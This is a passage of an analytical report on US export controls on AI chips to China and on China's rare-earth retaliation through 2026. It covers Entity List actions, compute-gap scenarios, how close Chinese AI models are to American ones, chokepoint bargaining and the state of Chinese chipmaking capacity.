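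On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. These were its first additions since October 2025 and came 17 months after Nvidia's own decision not to sell. One of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

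BIS justified the listings by citing a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that diversion happened. It now refuses licences to all seven companies by default. Malaysia's trade ministry told data centres not to serve the listed companies and is investigating with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips left the country (*Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*).

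McGuire, the former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left a footnote out of Megaspeed's Entity List entry that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods. He argued that Megaspeed could therefore still get Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. A BIS spokesperson replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made (Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS seems to be right about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* suggests that any gap applies to less powerful chips.

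### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, forecasts the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The US lead would then peak at 7 times China's total in 2027 and fall by 2030. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop unlicensed rentals and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which would raise the 2027 lead from 6 to 12 times China's total.

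By 2030, the result in either scenario depends on how many AI chips China can make. The table's last column converts Rhodium's ratios into Chinese computing power per 100 units installed in the United States.

| US policy | Chinese chip production | US lead in 2030 | Chinese computing power (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak growth | 5 times | 20 |
| Transactional | Strong growth | 3 times | 33 |
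| Strict enforcement | Weak growth | 17 times | 6 |
| Strict enforcement | Strong growth | 5 times | 20 |

Strict enforcement removes about 14 units of computing power from China if Chinese production grows weakly and about 13 if it grows strongly. With weak growth, it raises the ratio of American to Chinese computing power much more, from 5 to 17, only because China has so little computing power of its own. The larger ratio therefore doesn't mean that American policy is much more successful in that case. These figures assume that the American total is the same with or without strict enforcement.

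The ratios for 2027 imply that strict enforcement would halve the computing power available to Chinese companies, from about 17 to 8 units. This matches the Institute for Progress's estimates, in which rented and smuggled chips together make up nearly half of China's supply. But smuggled chips already in China will keep working, so to halve the total by 2027, Washington would have to close most foreign rentals quickly as well as stop new smuggling.

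ChinaTalk is less certain that the November rule will do so. It measures the rule's effect as the number of months the rule sets back China's frontier computing power. Each additional 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so the rule would have to stop more than half of that capacity to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title. The exemption for recommendation systems could prevent that. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, apparently ByteDance, whose video apps depend heavily on recommendations.

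Rhodium's comparison of policies also depends on whether strict enforcement changes how fast Chinese production grows. Huang and others argue that it would, because Chinese companies would have to buy more Chinese chips. If they are right, and production grows strongly under strict enforcement but weakly under the transactional policy, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give it a larger lead in 2027, which matters more if AI systems soon become able to build their own successors.

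The American total is an imperfect measure of what American AI developers can use, because it includes machines that serve foreign customers and ordinary businesses. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies might rent some of the same machines, which would count towards both countries' totals. American growth also depends on getting enough electricity and memory. Rhodium expects an outcome between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

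### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

In Rhodium's earlier *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (August 2026) called the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud services but judged China to be "at parity" in AI models.

Chinese AI models are slightly behind American ones. The Institute for Progress compared them using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the Institute put the overall American lead at about 6.5 months, meaning that the best Chinese model now does about as well as the best American model did 6.5 months ago.

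The Institute calculated that American developers used about 16 times as much computing power for training, and that this alone should have given them a lead of 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage would be worth

13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

By this rough rule, strict enforcement that doubled the American lead in installed chips in 2027 would add about three months to the lag in Chinese models. In 2030, raising the lead from 5 to 17 times would add nearly six months, and raising it from 3 to 5 times would add about two and a half months. These estimates apply if the lead in training compute grows as fast as the lead in installed chips. They would be about half as large if Chinese developers could keep catching up by other means as quickly as they have so far.

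### Why are Chinese models so close?

Chinese developers can rent much better chips for training than they can legally buy. William DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling them. The White House says Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. Chinese officials call the accusations against Moonshot unfounded.

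Rented chips explain why the gap in computing power isn't wider, but they can't explain why a 16-fold advantage in training produces a lead of only 6.5 months. A training run uses the same amount of computing power in Thailand as in China, so the 16-fold figure should already include rentals.

Better algorithms explain more of the difference. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that advancing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while matching an existing level of performance takes less each year. A developer a year behind can therefore match the leader's earlier results with far fewer chips. DeepSeek also made unusually good use of Nvidia's slower H800s by managing their memory carefully. But efficiency helps a follower stay close more than it helps it take the lead, because American companies can copy the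 methods DeepSeek publishes and run them on more chips.

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means asking a stronger model many questions and training their own model on its answers. The Institute for Progress thinks distillation explains why the American lead is 6.5 months rather than the expected 13. By its measure, halving the lead is equivalent to reducing the American advantage in computing power from 16 times to 4. This is probably an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the estimate could easily include the advantages Chinese developers get from reading American research and knowing which approaches have already worked.

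Popular rankings may make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, because most people's questions don't require the most advanced abilities. On Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Stanford's AI Index described this as a 2.7% gap, but the percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. On the usual interpretation of such ratings, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

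The gap was wider on a harder test, a joint American and British assessment in which Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest American models on cybersecurity tasks. Distillation may help less with these tasks if American developers block the dangerous answers that a Chinese company would need to copy.

Tests of a single model also don't show how many people a company can serve. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an updated version. In November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read, because it needed the computing power for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that computing shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. A company short of computing power can still produce an excellent model,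 but it can't try as many ideas or earn as much from the result.

### What would have happened without the controls?

Chinese companies would have had less computing power than American ones even if they could have bought any chip they wanted. Goldman Sachs expected five large American technology companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investments in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. That ratio, about 7.5 to 1, is close to Rhodium's estimate of the American lead in computing power. This suggests that the controls made little difference, unless they also reduced Chinese spending. They may have, because Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought the best chips.

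Their licence applications show more directly what they wanted. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips would have increased China's frontier computing power by about 30%. At 3.25 months per doubling, that equals five or six weeks of progress. Even with licences, the companies might have received fewer chips than they applied for, because Nvidia didn't have enough for all its customers.

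In a shortage, a chip refused to a Chinese company usually goes to another buyer, often an American one. Denial can therefore widen the gap by giving American developers more chips as well as leaving Chinese developers with fewer. The shortage is worldwide and has affected American developers too, so it may account for part of the rationing at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

China's own decisions make the damage from denial even harder to estimate. Beijing turned away H200s that Washington was prepared to license, so it is responsible for part of the present shortage. But it might have accepted them if earlier controls hadn't convinced it that American supply was unreliable, so any estimate depends on how much of its refusal is attributed to Washington. The controls also take time to affect models, because companies can train on stockpiled chips for years.

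Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese companies get around them by training their best models in foreign data centres, despite the legal risk. The companies would have little reason to do this if Chinese chips were nearly as good. Miller argues that privileged access to chips is an important reason for the American lead in AI, and that the 2022 decision to restrict them now looks prescient. No Chinese developer has held a lasting lead over the best American models since then, although China has plenty of engineers and electricity.

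Critics reply that the controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced AI, and that a six-month lag is a poor result after four years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread and that developers can increasingly improve models without more hardware. Jordamøn adds that repeated changes in American policy led Beijing to avoid American chips even when it could get them. On this view, the controls cost Nvidia sales, strengthened Huawei and barely delayed Chinese developers.

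Chinese developers have built models close to the frontier despite denial, as the critics say. The critics' suggestion that chips no longer matter is less convincing, since many of the models they cite were trained on Nvidia hardware. The evidence so far suggests that denial has set back the quality of Chinese developers' best models by months, not years, and has had a larger effect on how many users they can serve and how many experiments they can run.

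The November rule should provide a better test because it cuts off rented chips that Chinese companies were using for their most advanced work. Tencent's president has said the rule will slow the training of the company's Hunyuan models. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, and the result will show how well a leading developer can do without Nvidia. But American companies have also begun to crack down on distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

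## What happens when the target holds a chokepoint of its own?

A target with a chokepoint of its own can cut off something the other side needs and then bargain over both sets of restrictions. China did this with rare earths in 2025, and the United States paused one of its export rules and lowered some tariffs to restore supplies. In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls again. By early December China had threatened to retaliate but had left its most severe mineral restrictions suspended.

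### Early mineral controls that won nothing

In July 2023 China announced that from 1 August exporters would need licences to ship gallium, germanium and 12 related compounds to any country. Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) interpreted this as a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had introduced since 2022. A former Chinese vice minister of commerce, quoted by LexBlog, called the controls "just the beginning of China's countermeasures". Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, while companies waited for their first licences. Shipments then resumed. The United States made no concessions and tightened its chip rules that October.

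Days after those rules, China announced that exporters of some graphite products would need permits, and in August 2024 it announced controls on antimony. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* went beyond permits and banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle". It also ordered stricter checks on graphite and prohibited sales of any dual-use item, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, to the American military. Anyone in any country who passed the Chinese goods on to an American buyer could face legal action. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* noted that no earlier Chinese export rule had banned re-export so broadly.

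The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly 0.01% of its annual output. The real cost was probably lower because some Chinese metal still reached the United States despite the re-export ban. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico surged in the following months, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese metal. The Biden administration kept its chip controls and added more in January 2025.

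### Magnets in exchange for design software

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners, China began requiring licences for seven medium and heavy rare-earth elements. They include dysprosium and terbium, which help strong magnets work at high temperatures. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the requirement covers alloys, compounds and magnets, but exempts electronic components made from the magnets. A foreign manufacturer that couldn't get a licence for magnets could therefore buy a finished component from China, or move some of its production there.

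Applications piled up, and the delays caused a shortage without Chinese officials having to refuse anyone. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. European prices for dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked parts.

The two governments cut most of their new tariffs in mid-May, and American officials expected magnet shipments to recover. When shipments didn't recover quickly, Washington used a chokepoint of its own by requiring the three main sellers of chip-design software to get licences to supply China. It also held up jet-engine parts. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more rare-earth licences, and in early July the United States let the software sales resume. The reversal on Nvidia's H20, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked to magnets, came the same month.

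China kept the licensing requirement, so its officials could slow shipments again whenever they liked.

### The October rules and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced six sets of new controls, covering everything from batteries to rare-earth processing equipment. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) described one set as China's first claim to control certain rare-earth goods made in other countries.

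*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, components containing them, or materials for coating chips, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A $10,000 component would have needed permission if it contained $10 of these materials, compared with $2,500 of controlled American content under the usual American rule. The notice also covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that China was applying American methods with a notably low threshold.

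Part of China's notice targeted advanced computing. Officials would review case by case any exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for the equipment used to make them, or for AI research with potential military uses. Suppliers to TSMC's most advanced factories might therefore have needed Chinese licences. Beijing would have found it hard to trace $10 of dysprosium through several foreign companies, but it could have stopped supplying anyone who refused to provide the paperwork. In SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, the ministry defended controls on rare earths as a common international practice.

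Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, the United States paused its ownership rule for a year and cut a tariff linked to fentanyl from 20% to 10%. This lowered the overall tariff rate on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit*. China then also suspended its 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States.

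China traded away its controls on foreign-made goods before they were due to start on 1 December. Most of the measures the two governments gave up had been introduced within the previous six weeks. China kept its ban on supplying the American military and, as Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) noted, the April licences. The United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

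### How a cheap chip stopped car factories

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which often cost only a few cents. It is based in the Netherlands but owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the new American ownership rule extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch government took powers to block Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared the company would move essential technology and production out of Europe. A week later, a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

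Nexperia manufactured many of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the resulting chips to China, mostly to a plant in Dongguan, for cutting and packaging. On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from that plant. Later that month the Dutch headquarters stopped supplying the plant with wafers, so each half of the company was withholding something the other needed.

Honda halted a factory in Mexico on 28 October, 24 days after the Chinese ban, and reduced production in the United States and Canada. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, and few carmakers keep large stocks of such cheap parts. Suppose a $30,000 car contains $10 of Nexperia chips. Each dollar of missing chips then prevents $3,000 of production. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that found the same pattern, in which customers lost the most when their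 suppliers made specific, hard-to-replace inputs.

After Busan, China allowed exports of the chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. Wingtech didn't regain control, because the court's decision still applied. China resumed supplies in return for only part of what it wanted, and the car industry learned that it depended on a packaging plant few people had thought about.

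### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi had extended the truce before they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to keep the rare-earth controls suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*. China formally announced this on 9 November, a week before BIS released its rule on renting chips.

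The American chip rule came into force on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a framework they had announced in May. The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* adds that China's account of the meeting didn't mention rare earths or chip controls. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

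Beijing first responded to that rule with a warning. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

But a week later, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that the general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to military users remained. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* pointed out that Beijing could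 have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire on 27 November. The short extension gives it the same option in January.

Xi had several reasons to wait. He faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and would prefer stable relations until then. Waiting would also give him time to see how strictly Washington enforced the rule and to try to persuade Trump to relax it. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" it could use if the next American move on chips went further.

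Despite the suspension, The Standard reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged China to "fully and immediately" keep its Busan promises, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China can formally observe the truce while approving licences slowly, and outsiders can't easily tell a deliberate delay from ordinary bureaucracy.

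China also has ways to retaliate that don't involve minerals. In August 2026 it answered other American restrictions by tightening export controls on drones and starting a security review of imported printers and copiers (China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026)). In April it had issued Decree 835, which lets officials punish companies that help carry out foreign sanctions or export controls that China considers improper. A foreign chipmaker that refuses to sell to a Chinese customer to avoid an American penalty could therefore face a Chinese one. On 30 November the US government warned American companies that obeying American law could expose them to criminal charges or the seizure of assets in China, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches*.

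### Whose denial hurts sooner?

A buyer starts to suffer when its stocks run out, and the damage lasts until it finds a replacement. The first two rows of the table are based on what happened in 2025. The others are rough judgements based on how buyers use the goods.

| Good withheld | When the harm begins | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car chips | 3 to 4 weeks | Other makers' chips, after testing |
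| Rare-earth magnets | 1 to 2 months | Stocks, partial licensing, magnets that use less heavy rare earth |
| Gallium | Months, depending on stocks | Cheap storage, resale through other countries |
| Rented accelerators | As soon as the provider disconnects them | Other providers, data centres in the United States |
| Purchased accelerators | Gradually, over years | Chips already in use, Chinese-made chips |

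China can stop a factory completely by withholding minerals, since a car, for example, can't be finished without its magnets. American denial of chips usually slows a Chinese developer, which can still train models on last year's accelerators. The November rule makes American denial take effect faster, because a developer that rents chips has none left when its access ends.

The effect of a cutoff also depends on the company. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax lack comparable reserves or profitable businesses to support them, and they need to keep releasing models to raise money. A cutoff might therefore bankrupt Moonshot but only inconvenience Alibaba.

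Neither country can fully replace what the other withholds in less than a year or two. New rare-earth mines and refineries take years to build. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. China seems to have more power in a dispute that lasts a few months, because American car workers may be sent home before Chinese AI models fall noticeably behind. A longer dispute should increasingly favor the United States, unless China's chipmakers catch up faster than mineral refiners outside China do.

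### Why both sides hold back, and why one might act first

The columnist Andy Mukherjee argues that each country can do enormous economic damage to the other and knows that using its full power would invite a devastating response (Mukherjee, in *How the US and China are pursuing policies that may ultimately undermine*). This deters a government only if holding back will actually protect it. Suppose that cutting off its rival would bring a government a benefit B, and that the rival would certainly respond with a cutoff that costs R. Suppose too that there is a probability q that the rival will cut it off even if it does nothing. The government gains by acting first if

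B > (1 − q) × R

If B is $30 billion and R is $40 billion, a government that trusts its rival completely sets q at zero and holds back, because acting would lose it $10 billion. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of being cut off anyway, acting adds only $20 billion to its expected losses and leaves it $10 billion ahead. The break-even probability is 25%. Each new control can therefore weaken deterrence even if it does little damage, because it makes the other side expect more of them. The example leaves out the added loss from being cut off sooner rather than later, which would favour waiting.

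A government may also act early because its chokepoint is losing value. If American companies are stockpiling gallium and building refineries, a Chinese ban will hurt them less in three years than it would today. American supporters of strict chip controls have a similar reason to hurry. Rhodium Group describes the argument, made by Anthropic and many people who favour a tougher technology policy, that the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in computing power before AI systems can build their own successors. If that is right, delaying China by a year could be worth a serious shortage of magnets, but the shortage would be harder to justify for a temporary lead if AI progress is more gradual.

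Cutting off exports can't destroy the other side's means of retaliation the way a nuclear first strike might. If China stops selling gallium, the United States can still refuse to sell China accelerators, and an American chip ban leaves China's refineries untouched. Acting first may still catch the other side with low stocks. Licensing also lets governments escalate in small steps, for instance by approving fewer applications, and reverse those steps without admitting defeat. That makes a total cutoff less likely, though it may make minor disputes more frequent.

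### Does the United States now face its own methods?

In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Farrell and Newman argued that other countries had learned to use chokepoints against the United States, as it had long done to them. China had built an export-control system partly modelled on the American one. Meanwhile, they wrote, the Trump administration was weakening the agencies and alliances that American economic power depended on. Their earlier work held that controlling a hub is of little use without institutions that can exploit it, and by that reasoning the United States could lose power even if it kept all its technology.

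The events of 2025 fit this argument well. China copied the American rules on foreign-made goods and on subsidiaries, and used the threat of its own versions to get one of the American rules paused. Washington also let sales of design software and H20 chips resume while seeking magnets. There is also some evidence of institutional weakness, since the Treasury and the National Security Council had to write the November 2026 chip rule for a Commerce Department whose head favoured selling chips to China. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group told The Standard that China had gained strategic room, including some easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing.

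Later events better support the view that American advantages remain larger. The United States issued its strictest rule on Chinese access to computing power three days before a summit, and China responded by extending the suspension of its own ban. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports, without naming the companies, that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers stopped some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule. If so, they feared Washington more than Decree 835. Chinese developers still make great efforts to use Nvidia chips. The trade simulation described earlier also supports this view, since it found that China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States if all trade between them stopped.

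China's restraint has more than one possible explanation. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, says China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls", which implies that Beijing fears what Washington could do next. But Beijing may also be holding back because it expects Trump to loosen the rule, as he did with the H20 and H200. He has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

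Farrell and Newman's case is strongest on retaliation. China can clearly harm the United States in return for the use of American chokepoints, and it did so twice in 2025. It has had much less success in removing the controls it most objects to. The restrictions on the most advanced accelerators and on EUV machines have survived every round of bargaining so far, and China has mostly won back things that Washington had taken away only weeks or months before.

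## How long does a chokepoint last once it has been used?

A chokepoint can lose most of its power within two years after a government first uses it, or keep much of it for decades. South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning chips, within about two years of Japan restricting exports in 2019. China's rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, and a decade later Japan still bought roughly 60% of its rare earths from China. Chinese chipmakers have gone without ASML's EUV machines since 2019 and probably won't have commercial machines of their own until well into the 2030s.

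### How denial helps a substitute

A new supplier often struggles to find customers because its first products are worse than the ones they would replace. SMEE, a state-backed Chinese company, built a prototype lithography machine for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold almost no machines of this kind, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic machine in its factory. Chinese factories got more working chips from ASML's machines, so they bought those whenever they could.

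When export controls stop a factory from buying a foreign machine, it will try a domestic one, and other factories may switch early in case the next rule affects them. The controls also make it easier for their government to justify subsidies. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an article from the Washington think-tank CSIS, reports that Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

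Scale and tacit knowledge protect the incumbent. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers and spreads its development costs over customers worldwide, while a Chinese competitor can expect to sell mainly in China. Tacit knowledge is what engineers learn through practice and can't easily write down. People working on China's EUV project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Toolmakers also learn from customers who run thousands of wafers through a machine and report what goes wrong. Cutting off access can quickly bring a new supplier money and customers, but the supplier still needs years to gain this experience.

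### Why a controller may keep more power by demanding less

Clayton and colleagues use "anti-coercion policy" for measures that make it easier for a country's companies to refuse a hegemon's demands. A government can subsidise a domestic alternative or limit the use of the hegemon's product. It has more reason to do so if it expects the hegemon to demand a lot.

Suppose a foreign industry would earn $100 million a year with American chips and $70 million with domestic ones. Its government could spend $10 million a year improving the domestic chips, which would raise the industry's earnings with them to $90 million. The table compares what happens if Washington demands the full value of access or credibly promises never to demand more than $15 million.

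| American demand | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| The full value of access | Washington gets $30 million, the country keeps $70 million | Washington gets $10 million, the country keeps $80 million |
| At most $15 million | Washington gets $15 million, the country keeps $85 million | Washington gets $10 million, the country keeps $80 million |

Washington gets $10 million if it demands everything and $15 million if it limits its demands. The country pays for the subsidy only in the first case.

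The promise works only if the country believes it, and the reversals over the H20 and H200 have made American promises about chips harder to believe. A complete ban gives the buyer a strong reason to improve the alternative, because the buyer has nothing else to use. A ban can still make sense for a government that cares more about delaying a rival now than about having power over it in ten years.

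### What Japan replaced after 2010

China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Prices of several rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011, partly because China had also cut its export quotas for every other country.

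Japan budgeted about 100 billion yen for recycling, substitutes and new mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for a long-term supply of rare earths. Lynas was processing ore in Malaysia by 2013. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% before the dispute to about 60% a decade later.

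High prices didn't last long enough to support every new producer. Molycorp, which had reopened a large mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of world rare earth mining fell to 69% by 2025, but it still does 90% of the refining. Japan remained almost wholly dependent on China for dysprosium and terbium until Lynas began separating dysprosium in 2025. China restricted both elements, among others, that April, so it could still cause a rare earth shortage 15 years after it first did so.

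### What South Korea replaced after 2019

In July 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had used as forced labour in the Second World War. Each licence could take up to 90 days. According to reports at the time, Japan made as much as 70% of the world's hydrogen fluoride and 90% of the other two materials, fluorinated polyimide and photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines print on.

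*Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Beaumier and Cartwright, 2024) found that Japan had much less control over hydrogen fluoride than its market share suggested. Japanese companies bought the raw chemical from China, purified it and sold it to South Korea. Korean chipmakers could therefore draw on their reserves while local companies, with help from Japanese ones, restored purification capacity. Imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020. South Korea's chip exports in 2021 were only 1.2% below those of 2018, its best year before the dispute.

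Photoresists were harder to replace. South Korea bought some from Belgium, and some Japanese companies moved production to South Korea or elsewhere to avoid the restrictions. The Japanese government lost some of its authority over the supply, but chipmakers still depended on Japanese companies, and Japan remained the main source of South Korea's photoresist imports. South Korea's new supply of hydrogen fluoride made it more dependent on China. Japan ended the special restrictions in March 2023. It had granted some licences throughout, so the case doesn't show how South Korea would have coped with a complete cutoff.

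American controls on Huawei did more damage because they also covered chips made outside the United States. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC. A new version of the foreign direct product rule ended that in August 2020. Huawei's chairman estimated the cost at $30 billion a year. Three years later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China by SMIC.

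### How many advanced chips can China make?

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip with N+3, its third 7-nanometre process. N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, a process TSMC introduced in 2020, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). SMIC does this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines by printing a single layer in several exposures with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of a defect.

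A company can demonstrate a process with a few working chips, but it needs a reasonable yield to produce them in volume. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the yield is roughly

Yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If, for illustration, there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 6.65-square-centimetre chips would work, compared with 45% of 4-square-centimetre chips. The logic chips in Huawei's 2025 and 2026 accelerators are approximately these sizes, respectively, according to Epoch AI, which thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC's yields are worse than TSMC's.

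Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ at least threefold. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a report in February that China was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Some of the difference may arise because the first estimate is of actual output and the second is of capacity. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that a second manufacturer, Hua Hong, might produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

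For AI accelerators, this disagreement matters less than it might seem. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, each with two logic chips. Assuming, for illustration, 60 working chips per wafer, those accelerators would take 50,000 wafers, or two and a half months of production at 20,000 wafers a month. Phone chips use some of the same capacity, but a shortage of memory limits Huawei's accelerator output more than the supply of logic chips does.

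SMIC's factories also depend on foreign equipment more than their output suggests. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that China made its 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines it bought from ASML before the restrictions. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project.

### How close is China to making its own lithography machines?

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun making immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC uses for advanced chips. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described this more modestly as a step towards limited commercial deployment. China may make about five of these machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year (James, 2026,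 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

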